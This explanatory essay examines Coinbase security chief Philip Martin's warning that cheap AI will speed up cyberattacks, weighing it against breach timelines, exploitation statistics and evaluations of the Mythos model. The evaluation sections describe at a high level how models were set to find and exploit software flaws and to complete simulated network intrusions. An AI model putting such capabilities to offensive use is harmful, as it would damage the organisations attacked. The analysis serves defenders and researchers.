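# The Coinbase security chief's warning about cheap AI and cyberattacks

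## What Philip Martin said, and the terms needed to judge it

On 29 May 2026 *Fortune* published *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has started. Most companies aren't ready*, an article by Philip Martin, the chief security officer of Coinbase. Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, lets people buy, sell and store digital money such as Bitcoin. Martin argues that attackers who once spent weeks on a serious break-in will soon need only hours, because AI models are getting cheaper to run and can now find software weaknesses that human experts have missed for decades. He also expects attacks to become cheaper and more frequent. He urges companies to use AI in their own defence and to plan for intruders that work at machine speed.

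### Martin and his employer

Martin spent a decade as a US Army counterintelligence agent and then held senior security posts at Amazon and at Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to his Fortune contributor page, *Philip Martin*. At Palantir he built and led the teams for security engineering and for incident response (the work a company does once it finds an intruder), according to Software Engineering Daily's *Security at Coinbase with Philip Martin* (2025). His job at Coinbase covers both physical and digital security. He also manages the insurance that would pay out after a breach, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Philip Martin*.

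So he knows the work firsthand and has a stake in it. Coinbase holds a great deal of money that a thief can move over the internet. In Nihill's interview with him, *Coinbase CSO Philip Martin knows that security isn’t forever*, Martin called the company "one of the larger targets out there today for bad actors". He said that other industries see much the same techniques of attack and defence, but that Coinbase is more likely to be attacked. His sense of what is normal comes from a company that sees unusually skilled attackers.

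Coinbase also had a commercial reason to care who gets the strongest AI models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic was giving selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model it described as dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 14 April The Information reported that Coinbase had been in "close communication" with Anthropic about it. Some large banks and technology companies, including Goldman Sachs, already had access by then, while crypto companies were still waiting, according to Stocktwits' *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ Triggers Scramble Among Coinbase, Binance*. Six weeks later Martin praised Anthropic and its peers in *Fortune* for releasing such abilities carefully and giving defenders a head start, but he did not mention the talks. This does not make his argument wrong, but he was praising a policy from which his employer hoped to benefit.

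He also left out Coinbase's most expensive recent security failure. In May 2025 the company disclosed that criminals had bribed its customer-service agents to steal user data and had then demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay, and Fortune (2025) put the likely cost of repairs and refunds at $180 million to $400 million. The RSA Conference biography still describes Martin's record as "without ever experiencing a breach". The bribed agents already had access to the data, so the criminals didn't need an AI model to find a hole in the software. An article about AI need not cover bribery, but the threat Martin describes is one of several, even at Coinbase.

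Much of his worry predates the AI argument. He told Roberts (2023), in *Coinbase's security team has fought crypto hackers for a decade*, that the industry was storing tens of billions of dollars in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. He added that many of the code libraries they rely on had gaping holes. Two years later, in his interview with Nihill, his chief worry was attacks through software that companies get from others. Both dangers reappear in the *Fortune* article, which adds that AI speeds them up. His earlier warnings count in his favour, since they show that he did not invent the dangers to suit a fashion. They also mean that part of the warning would hold even if AI models could not find software flaws.

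### What he reports and what he predicts

Martin writes, "Today, that shift favors the defender," and gives two reasons. Defenders usually know their own systems better than any outsider, and the most capable models are expensive to run and controlled by a few companies, which let defenders have them first. He does not write that hackers already use cheap AI to break into companies, though the headline can easily give that impression.

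Martin places the cheap tools in the future. He expects the hardware needed to run such a model to fall steeply in price over "a year or two", and even then he sees the capability coming within reach of "any well-resourced attacker group", not every petty criminal. He says attackers will operate at machine speed "soon enough", and he describes his own job as planning for threats "that don't fully exist yet". In one sentence he also describes the present, writing that AI "is and will continue to change how cyberattacks occur", but he names no attack in which the attacker used AI.

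Two other *Fortune* pieces from the same year probably feed the confusion, because a reader who half remembers all three could credit Martin with a claim that other people made. In January, Goldman's (2026) newsletter *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, which featured Omer Nevo of the AI security company Irregular, treated hacking as already cheap. On 9 June, eleven days after Martin's article, Nolan (2026), in *AI is supercharging cyberattacks*, described automated hacking and AI-powered scams as threats that companies already faced. Her headline ended with almost the same words as his, "and most companies aren't ready".

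Events have since moved towards the stronger version. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described a run of reports that criminals were moving from experimenting with AI to using it in real attacks. In November, Martin's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that attackers increasingly use the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Says AI Agents Review Every Line Before Code Deployment*. Yet in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were still forecasting an increase. They signed an open letter warning that such attacks "will become far more widespread" in the coming months, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. It is fairest to judge Martin on what he forecast in May, and to test that forecast against what attackers have done since.

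### The stages of an intrusion

Martin's article uses "attack" for several activities, and there is no reason to assume AI speeds them all up equally. A simple account of an intrusion has four stages.

Attackers first choose a target by working out which company has something worth taking, which of its employees can reach it and what software those employees use. Martin opens with a 2019 attack on Coinbase, in which the first emails to employees contained nothing harmful. The attackers exchanged several rounds of messages to make sure the recipients were worth attacking, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Responding to Firefox 0-days in the wild*, a summary of Coinbase's account.

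Next, attackers have to get in. One way is through a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. To use it, they need an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Many intruders need neither, because they have a stolen password, or can deceive an employee into helping them (known as social engineering), or can bribe one.

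The first machine intruders reach seldom holds what they came for, so they move to others on the same network, which is called *lateral movement*. Along the way, they usually try to gain wider permissions than the captured account gave them, which is called *privilege escalation*. Finally, they take or destroy something. They may copy data out, which Martin calls by the standard term *exfiltration*, or encrypt the victim's files and demand money for the key, as ransomware gangs do.

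Each stretch is timed separately. *Preparation time* runs from choosing a target to the first attempt to break in. *Breakout time* runs from the intruder's first foothold to reaching another machine or higher privileges. *Containment time* measures the defenders' response, from the first alert to the moment the intruder can go no further. Martin shifts between these intervals. The weeks in his 2019 story are preparation time, but his warning that lateral movement will outpace human responders compares breakout time with containment time. Proof that AI has shortened one interval would not show whether it has shortened the others.

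### Zero-days

Martin defines *zero-day* as "undiscovered software vulnerabilities". The term usually has a narrower and more useful meaning, which is a vulnerability that has no fix available when an attacker uses it. "Undiscovered" can't be literally right, because at least the attacker has discovered the flaw.

His own example shows the difference. The attackers of 2019 combined two flaws in the Firefox browser. One let them run code inside the browser, and the other let that code out of the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Samuel Groß, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, had found the first flaw on 15 April and reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, nearly two months before the attack, according to Digital Guardian's *Firefox Users Urged to Patch Zero Day Following Attack*. It was still a zero-day when the attackers used it against Coinbase,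 because users did not yet have a fix. The second flaw fits Martin's wording better. Mozilla (2019) credited Coinbase's own security team with reporting it, and released the fix on 20 June, the same week as the attack.

The distinction affects how much reassurance to take from defenders' use of AI. Because zero-days are unfixed flaws rather than undiscovered ones, a model that finds them for defenders doesn't eliminate them. A company that learns of a thousand new vulnerabilities still has to deal with them until someone writes the repairs and customers install them.

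### Frontier models and open-weight models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and it usually runs on its developer's own servers. Customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can choose its customers, monitor their requests and cut them off. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, are public. Once people have copies, the developer cannot monitor their use or take the model back. Both the head start that Martin welcomes and his fear about how it will end depend on this difference.

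### The argument in six premises

Martin writes as a practitioner giving advice and does not number his steps. Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Serious attacks used to need weeks.** Martin supports this with one case, the 2019 attack. He ranks it among the most advanced ever aimed at a company, which makes it a vivid example and a poor guide to how long ordinary attacks take.

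2. **Frontier models have crossed a threshold in finding flaws.** Here too he has one piece of evidence, a model's discovery of a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. He leaves the model unnamed at that point; ForkLog, a crypto news site, identifies it as Mythos. He adds that Coinbase uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems, without giving results.

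3. **The cost will fall, and open-weight equivalents will follow.** This is a forecast. Martin puts figures on the fall in hardware prices but shows no source or calculation for them. On open-weight models he writes that "history is clear", and names no instance.

4. **Attackers will then work in hours.** He asserts this. He cites no attack or test that ran at such a speed.

5. **Defenders win only where they know more than attackers.** Martin argues for this from the nature of the work and offers no data. His word for the knowledge in question is *context*: the code, logs, architecture and history of a system.

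6. **Most companies are not ready.** This is an assertion, and it appears only in the headline.

The third premise has gained support since Martin wrote. Later in the year, Greg Brockman reported in *The Defender's Window* that several companies had released open-weight models with hacking abilities only a few months behind the frontier. Brockman is hardly neutral, since he co-founded OpenAI, and he was explaining why defenders should hurry. His report is evidence about the arrival of the models, not about Martin's price forecast.

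A bigger problem is the step from the second premise to the fourth. Finding a flaw is only one task within the second stage of an intrusion. To carry out a whole attack in hours, a model or the person directing it must also choose the victim, turn the flaw into a working exploit and find a way through an unfamiliar network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up, treats identifying vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate abilities, and expects the threat to grow as models improve at both. The OpenBSD bug is evidence that models can identify vulnerabilities. Martin may well be right about the rest of the attack, but that claim needs other evidence.

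The fifth premise is a little stronger than Martin's wording. He writes that defenders "should win" where they can use the tools first and at scale, and that the problem is "more significant" where both sides have equal context, but he does not say that defenders lose there. His example is decentralised finance, or DeFi, which consists of financial services that run on smart contracts whose code is public. Attackers can read that code as easily as auditors can, so the outcome depends on who has the better model and who searches more thoroughly. The same is true of much of the open-source software that ordinary companies use.

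Martin's third and fifth premises together make his warning more specific than the headline. Defenders today have earlier access to strong models and know their own systems better than attackers do. Cheap open-weight models would remove the advantage of early access, but they would not by themselves give an attacker a company's private code or logs. By Martin's reasoning, the danger should therefore rise soonest for public code and whoever depends on it, while a bank's internal systems should keep some of their protection for longer. He does not draw this distinction when he advises companies in general to prepare for an attacker moving at machine speed.

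The sixth premise may not be Martin's. Editors commonly write magazine headlines, and the similar wording above Nolan's piece suggests that the magazine uses it as a stock phrase. In the body of the article, Martin comes closer to saying the opposite when he writes that security teams "across industries" have been quietly preparing for the change. His recommendations imply that many companies still have work to do, but he offers no survey or count.

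## How long an attack takes, and what AI could shorten

Martin expects preparation time to shrink from weeks to hours, but many of the statistics people quote for such claims instead measure breakout time or *time to exploitation*. The latter runs from the day a vulnerability or its fix becomes public to the day somebody uses the vulnerability in an attack.

The three measures can differ widely for the same attack. For example, a gang might buy an exploit for a flaw published a year ago, break in a few hours after choosing a victim, and reach a second machine twenty minutes later. Its preparation time would be a few hours and its breakout time twenty minutes. If nobody had used the flaw before, the time to exploitation would be a year.

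### The 2019 attack, with dates

On 30 May 2019 about a dozen Coinbase employees received an email from someone calling himself Gregory Harris, a research grants administrator at the University of Cambridge. He asked for help judging projects competing for an award and referred to the recipients' backgrounds. Coinbase described the attack in a blog post that August, summarised in CoinDesk's *Coinbase Sets Out How It Foiled a 'Sophisticated' Hacking Attack* and Naked Security's *Coinbase explains background to June zero-day Firefox attack*. The attackers had taken over or created two Cambridge email accounts, so the messages came from the university's real domain. The emails got past the spam filter, several employees replied, and the correspondence went on for more than two weeks without anyone becoming suspicious.

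The harmful message came on 17 June at 6:31 a.m. Pacific time. It contained a link that, if opened in Firefox, used two flaws in the browser to install malware. By then the attackers had cut some 200 initial targets down to five. It is unclear how 200 targets fit with a first batch of a dozen emails. Some of the 200 may have worked elsewhere, since Martin said at the time that Coinbase was not the only crypto organisation under attack, according to Tenable's *CVE-2019-11707, CVE-2019-11708* (2019).

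One employee reported the message as suspicious, and automated alerts also fired. Coinbase detected and blocked the attack within hours. It found one affected computer, revoked all the credentials on it and locked the employee's accounts.

Only parts of the attack were advanced. The attackers used two zero-days, but Apple's built-in malware scanner had since 2016 contained a signature that could detect the program they were installing. Samuel Groß, the Project Zero researcher who had reported one of the flaws in April, notes this in his later write-up, *CVE-2019-11707* (2020).

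### Nine weeks without a fix

While the attackers were writing to Coinbase's staff, Mozilla already had a fix for the flaw that Groß had reported. saelo's *Spidermonkey*, the bug report that Groß filed under his user name, shows the delay. The Mozilla engineer who wrote the fix had to state on the standard approval form how easily somebody could construct an exploit from it. He answered that it was "not super easy but it's possible". The fix came too late for the version of Firefox that was about to ship, so Mozilla scheduled it for 5 June, to go out with the next one.

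Groß wrote in a tweet of 19 June, which the vulnerability database Vulners reproduces, that the first public fix had landed "about a week ago" because Mozilla holds security fixes back until close to a release. Ordinary users received it on 18 June, the day after the attack and nine weeks after his report. So for several days before the attack, anyone who followed Mozilla's code could read the fix while most people were still running the vulnerable version.

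Coinbase thought it unlikely that the attackers had learned of the flaw from Groß's report, and Groß also treats the two discoveries as independent. The attackers triggered the flaw in a different way from his test program. He describes it as a variant of a common pattern of error that researchers had found several times in all the main browsers since at least early 2018. In early 2020, browser makers fixed two more similar flaws that attackers had also used.

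The other flaw, which let the attackers' code escape the browser's sandbox, gives a rough limit on how long they worked. According to Naked Security, one of the two flaws became usable only after a change to Firefox on 12 May. It was presumably the sandbox flaw, because Groß had already demonstrated his against an earlier version in April. If so, the attackers found it, built an exploit and used it within 36 days, which is quick but not extraordinary. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites a 2017 RAND Corporation study that found professionals needed a median of 22 days to turn a zero-day into a working exploit.

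### The same attack with AI

Suppose a group repeats the attack in 2026 with a capable AI model that does all the technical work in an afternoon. It finds the two flaws, builds the exploit, copies the university's web pages and reads up on 200 employees. That assumption is generous but not absurd for a flaw like the one Groß reported. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who doubts that AI has made hackers faster, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026) that models find zero-days by looking for variations on insecure code that people have documented for decades. He means to downplay what models can do, but his account also fairly describes what somebody had to do to find this flaw.

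The technical work, at least for the sandbox flaw, could have taken at most 36 days, from 12 May to 17 June. The first 18 passed before "Harris" had written to anyone, and a model could remove nearly all of them. The other 18 passed between his first email and the link. A model could shorten this period much less, because it can compose a reply in seconds but still has to wait for the employee to answer. If he writes once a day, five exchanges take five days however quickly the attacker replies. By this estimate, AI would cut the attack from about five weeks to two and a half, which is still far longer than Martin's "hours".

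The estimate assumes that the attackers had finished their exploit before they sent the first email. They registered the web domain that delivered it two days before that email, on 28 May, so they had at least begun preparing by then. But if they were still working on the code in June, some of the friendly correspondence was only filler, and AI would save more time than estimated.

A better argument for Martin's version starts from why the attackers were so patient. They vetted their targets carefully and sent the link to five people. A zero-day loses most of its value once a defender notices it, as happened here within days, so a group that has one has good reason to use it sparingly. Martin writes that the attackers needed weeks of work and rare zero-days "to get one shot at us". If AI makes such exploits cheap, an attacker has less reason to hold back and can send the link to all 200 people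 on the first morning. The attack then takes hours because the attacker skips the weeks of building trust.

People are less likely to click a link from a stranger than one from someone they have corresponded with for two weeks, and a link sent to 200 people is more likely to be reported than one sent to five. One such report helped stop the 2019 attack. An AI-driven version that skipped the correspondence and the selection of targets would probably be faster but easier to detect. Whether that would help the attacker depends on how much they could do before the defenders reacted.

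Criminals have several ways to win a victim's trust, and the slow approach used in 2019 was never the quickest. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that police took down in January 2021, stole its victims' mailboxes and replied to emails the victims had not yet answered, so each message arrived from a known contact in the middle of a real conversation. Hutchins cites it as an example of automation without generative AI. Other attackers now telephone, often posing as an employee who needs help from the company's IT desk, and get an answer at once. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that voice calls opened 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, while email phishing had fallen to 6% (Kutscher, 2026).

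Mozilla's delay would also matter more today. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes a developer who found that his own AI agents could locate an unpublished flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public fix was available. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that the open-source custom of keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready may not survive. In 2019 Mozilla's fix was in public code for several days, and it was "possible" for a skilled person to work back from it to an exploit. With a model that can find a flaw from a rough description, a group that had no zero-day of its own could have made one in that time. AI would then have let more groups carry out the attack, whatever its effect on how long the attack took.

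### The breach that needed no flaw

AI could speed up far less of Coinbase's more damaging incident. On 11 May 2025 someone emailed the company, claiming to have customers' account data and internal documents. The data had come from the bribed overseas support agents, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Coinbase* (2025). The criminals wanted to use it to trick customers into sending them money. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum for information leading to an arrest. It said that the attackers had obtained no passwords, private keys or funds, and it promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked.

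Of the three intervals, only preparation applies here. There was no time to exploitation because there was no software vulnerability, and no breakout to time because insiders did the stealing. Preparation meant finding underpaid or unhappy people and persuading them to break the law. A model could help draw up a list of candidates or write the first message, but it can't do much to shorten the time a person takes to decide whether to accept a bribe.

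AI could have helped the criminals more after the theft than before it. Someone who holds the stolen records of many customers has to contact them one at a time and convince each of them, and language models are good at this kind of repetitive work with words. Nothing suggests the criminals used one, but if they had, it would have let them defraud more people, with little effect on how soon the theft happened.

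Bribery is an unusual way in, but most intrusions do not begin with a software flaw either. Kutscher reports that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. Exploits were the most common route for the sixth year running, but about two thirds of the intrusions began in other ways, including phone calls and access left over from an earlier break-in. Even a model that found flaws instantly would directly speed up entry in only about a third of such cases.

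### Breakout time

The most quoted figure for what happens after a break-in comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026), which put the average breakout time of criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025. It called this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes of the break-in.

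CrowdStrike's 29-minute average covers what it calls eCrime, meaning crime for profit, so it leaves out government spies. It also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, including those whom defenders stopped, because their intrusions have no breakout time to record.

In the 2019 attack, Coinbase took hours to detect and block an intruder on one computer, though it did so before any money moved. At the average speed of 2025, a criminal would have reached another machine well within that time. Martin therefore has a stronger case about the period after the click than about the weeks before it, at least for companies that respond no faster than Coinbase did then.

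CrowdStrike presents AI as the cause of the acceleration. It cites an 89% increase in a year in the activity of groups that use AI, and gives a few examples. In one that bears directly on breakout, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Punk Spider used AI-written scripts to steal login credentials faster, and many intruders use stolen credentials to move around a network. But CrowdStrike does not compare the breakout times of intruders who used AI with those of intruders who did not, so it does not show that AI caused the fall to 29 minutes, only that the fall happened in the same year as the rise in AI use.

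Mandiant measured a much steeper fall and gave it a different explanation. Many ransomware attacks involve two groups, one that breaks in and another that takes over and does the damage. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes this to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. The hand-off gives the second group access, which it may not use until later.

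Some intruders are in no hurry. The median time an intruder went undetected in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. It was 122 days in espionage cases and in those where North Koreans had been hired as IT workers. A spy who wants to read a company's mail for a year gains little from reaching a second machine in 27 seconds, and risks setting off an alarm.

### From disclosure to exploitation

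Time to exploitation has the most data, but sources agree on it the least. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's series, which measures time relative to the release of a fix. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, uses the records of his employer VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports figures from another security company, Rapid7, which measures the time until CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its public list of those that attackers are known to use.

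| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Help Net Security | Release of a fix | Exploitation | Mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, about −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck, in Garrity | Publication of the flaw | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7, in Infosecurity Magazine | Publication of the flaw | Listing by CISA | Median down from 8.5 days to 5, mean from 61 to 28.5, in its report on 2025 |

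All three series are falling, but Rapid7's median for 2025 is 5 days and VulnCheck's is 120, because the companies count different flaws. VulnCheck's list is much longer than CISA's, and a third of its entries for the first half of 2026 concern software for managing websites, mostly WordPress add-ons. Of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck caught attackers using against its decoy machines in that period, CISA had listed only 12. Comparing Rapid7's number for one year with VulnCheck's for another could therefore produce a false trend.

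A mean of −7 days does not imply that attackers typically strike a week before the fix. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its fix and another 16 days after, the mean is −7. A few zero-days that spies have used quietly for months can pull the average below zero. Once it is below zero, the average increasingly reflects how many flaws attackers find before anyone publishes them and how long they keep them secret. It no longer measures how fast people turn a published flaw into an exploit, which is the task AI most obviously speeds up.

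Garrity's half-year figures are the most recent of these series, and they are mixed. The median fell by a third, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost exactly as many as in 2024 and 2025. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months, and the number of known exploited ones by 10%. If AI had let attackers use every new flaw within hours, the 31-day count should have jumped, but it did not. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, so the count for early 2026 may still grow.

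His data also stop at the end of June. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery and exploitation. The same company had taken a different tone in Kutscher's review of 2025, which said that Mandiant did not regard that year as the one in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and blamed the vast majority of them on human and systemic failures.

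### Hutchins's objection

Hutchins became known in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, ransomware that spread between computers without human help. His essay disputes security vendors' claim that AI has brought hackers to "machine speed", arguing that they reached it long ago. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled its victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable computer within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million machines. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins reckons that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

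He accepts that intruders are getting faster. In a ransomware attack, people still mostly move through the network and gain privileges by hand, and breakout time measures this stage. He uses CrowdStrike's own graph to point out that average breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. He looked for a reliable benchmark comparing the breakout times of AI-powered and human attacks and found none. The British government's test of Mythos on a simulated company network came with no timings.

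This works as a reply to CrowdStrike, because a decline that began before its supposed cause is poor evidence for that cause, and the vendors who make the claim sell the remedy. But the graph supports him less firmly than he suggests. It covers only 2021 to 2025, and only one of its year-on-year changes, from 2021 to 2022, came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

He could have made the point better with time to exploitation. Ezra and Zhang, using Mandiant's data, report that the average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020–21 and 32 in 2021–22, so it had halved before most people had heard of generative AI. It then fell to five days in 2023 and below zero in 2024. Ezra and Zhang think AI matters a great deal, but they acknowledge that the average fell below zero before AI agents existed, and they attribute this to professional attackers, mostly state groups and ransomware crews.

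AI could still be a cause now, since a trend can have different causes in 2020 and 2026, and Hutchins's evidence doesn't settle the question for the later years. He says most attackers have not adopted the technology, "at least not yet", and promises to be the first to raise the alarm if they do. Martin's warning was also a forecast, so breakout times up to 2025 can't refute it.

The worms are a weaker argument against Martin than against the vendors, because a worm is fast only at spreading. WannaCry relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built and then lost control of. Microsoft released the fix in March 2017, and the exploit leaked a month later. WannaCry, which Hutchins calls the fastest-spreading ransomware in history, struck 59 days after the fix by Ezra and Zhang's count, which leaves out the agency's earlier work. A worm also uses the same method on every machine,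 while Martin is worried about the skilled labour that comes before the spread and about an intruder that can adapt to the network it finds. By November, Ezra and Zhang could cite an AI-run campaign, launched on 31 August, that went from an empty workspace to its first real victim in under four hours. It used flaws that had been public for four days and didn't depend on first winning an employee's trust.

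Hutchins's explanation of why criminals still do the middle of an intrusion by hand may support Martin's argument. Hutchins writes that the routes through most company networks are so alike that a simple script could follow them without AI. He says criminals haven't written one because they already succeed often enough, and automation would take time and money to build. That reason holds only while the script is expensive to write, and AI models have made scripts cheap to write. The model wouldn't have to run during the attack, so its slowness in answering "hello" wouldn't matter.

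## What AI models can do against software and networks

Martin cites a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug as evidence that AI has crossed a threshold, but that example concerns only finding flaws. Turning a flaw into a working exploit and carrying an intrusion through a whole network are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one of the three and poor at the others.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the policy it uses to rate its own models. A model gets the top cybersecurity rating, Critical, if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only the general goal.

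### Finding flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's own account of the OpenBSD bug. The bug lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. An attacker could do this repeatedly, which would hurt a company that relies on OpenBSD for its firewall, but could not use the bug to read files or take control. The bug combines small programming errors, hard to recognize as dangerous, in code that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998. They have since fixed it.

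The search needed little human skill. Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated environment, started the company's coding agent, running on Mythos Preview, and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They first had the model rank the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. They then ran many copies of the model, each on a different file, starting with the most promising, so that the copies would not all report the same bug. At the end, another copy checked whether the reported bugs were real and important.

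The researchers ran this search about a thousand times on OpenBSD, at a total cost of less than $20,000. It turned up several dozen other findings, but the crash was the most serious. Martin's example therefore shows AI finding a way to crash a famously careful piece of software, not a way to break into it. The model did discover the bug rather than remember it from its training data, since nobody had known about it before.

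Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that other researchers had tested for years with millions of random files. Anthropic says it has found thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. That total was hard to check when the company published in April, because it withheld nearly all the details. Developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Experts hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sends these experts the bugs it considers most severe, so the 198 may not be typical.

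Later events suggest that the flood was real. In November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

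In the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches, the model could read the source code, which an intruder often can't. Mythos can partly make up for missing source code by reconstructing a plausible version from the finished program, and Anthropic used this method to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. This weakens some of the protection that Philip Martin expects from superior context. Attackers can take apart a program that a company ships to its customers, but outsiders have no copy of one that runs only on the company's own servers.

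### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Models could find serious flaws before Mythos. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, found them almost everywhere they looked. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus had found, and all of them proved real. But Opus succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. In the same experiment, Mythos produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. If models crossed a threshold in the spring of 2026, it was in exploiting flaws, although the example Martin chose is about finding them.

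The Firefox experiment left out the browser's sandbox. The people who attacked Coinbase in 2019 needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox, so each of those 181 exploits corresponds to roughly half of what they built. Anthropic also describes a complete attack that its researchers put together with the model. Visiting a web page was enough to give the attacker access to the core of the visitor's operating system.

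Mythos did work alone on FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, after the initial request. In several hours, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The target was easier than most because the protections that usually block such an attack did not cover that piece of code.

Expert testers told Anthropic that Mythos wrote some exploits in hours that would have taken them weeks. Their comparison covers the single task of writing exploits, while Martin predicts the same speedup for whole attacks.

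Linux was harder for Mythos to attack. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better at attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to let such a user take full control. It also found a flaw in software that keeps a cloud provider's customers separate, but could not build a working exploit for it.

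One of Anthropic's regular tests gives a rough idea of how much more often Mythos finds flaws than exploits them. The researchers ran Mythos once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. It produced 595 crashes of the two mildest grades and took full control of ten programs, or about one takeover for every 60 mild crashes. The older models didn't take full control of any. Many crashes may be impossible to turn into anything worse.

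Anthropic has an interest in impressive results, so outside tests are useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos exercises in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

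Scores on such tests can overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have done better on the original test partly because it remembered published material about those vulnerabilities. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos on known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published exploitation guides. The recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

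### A network built to be broken into

AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion by itself on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. According to The Decoder, the range it used in April, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The designers planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them in a sequence.

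Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16.

Even a small chance of failure at each step makes a long attack likely to fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of getting through each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. To finish 3 attempts in 10, the model must succeed at about 96% of the steps it tries, because 0.96 to the power of 32 is roughly 0.3. Raising the success rate per step to a little over 98% would double the completion rate to 6 in 10. Real attempts are messier, since some steps are harder than others and a model can try again. But the calculation shows how a model that is good at single tasks can still fail at most intrusions, and how a small improvement can produce a sudden jump in the completion rate.

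Mythos Preview improved within weeks. In May, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had never completed Cooling Tower, and had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

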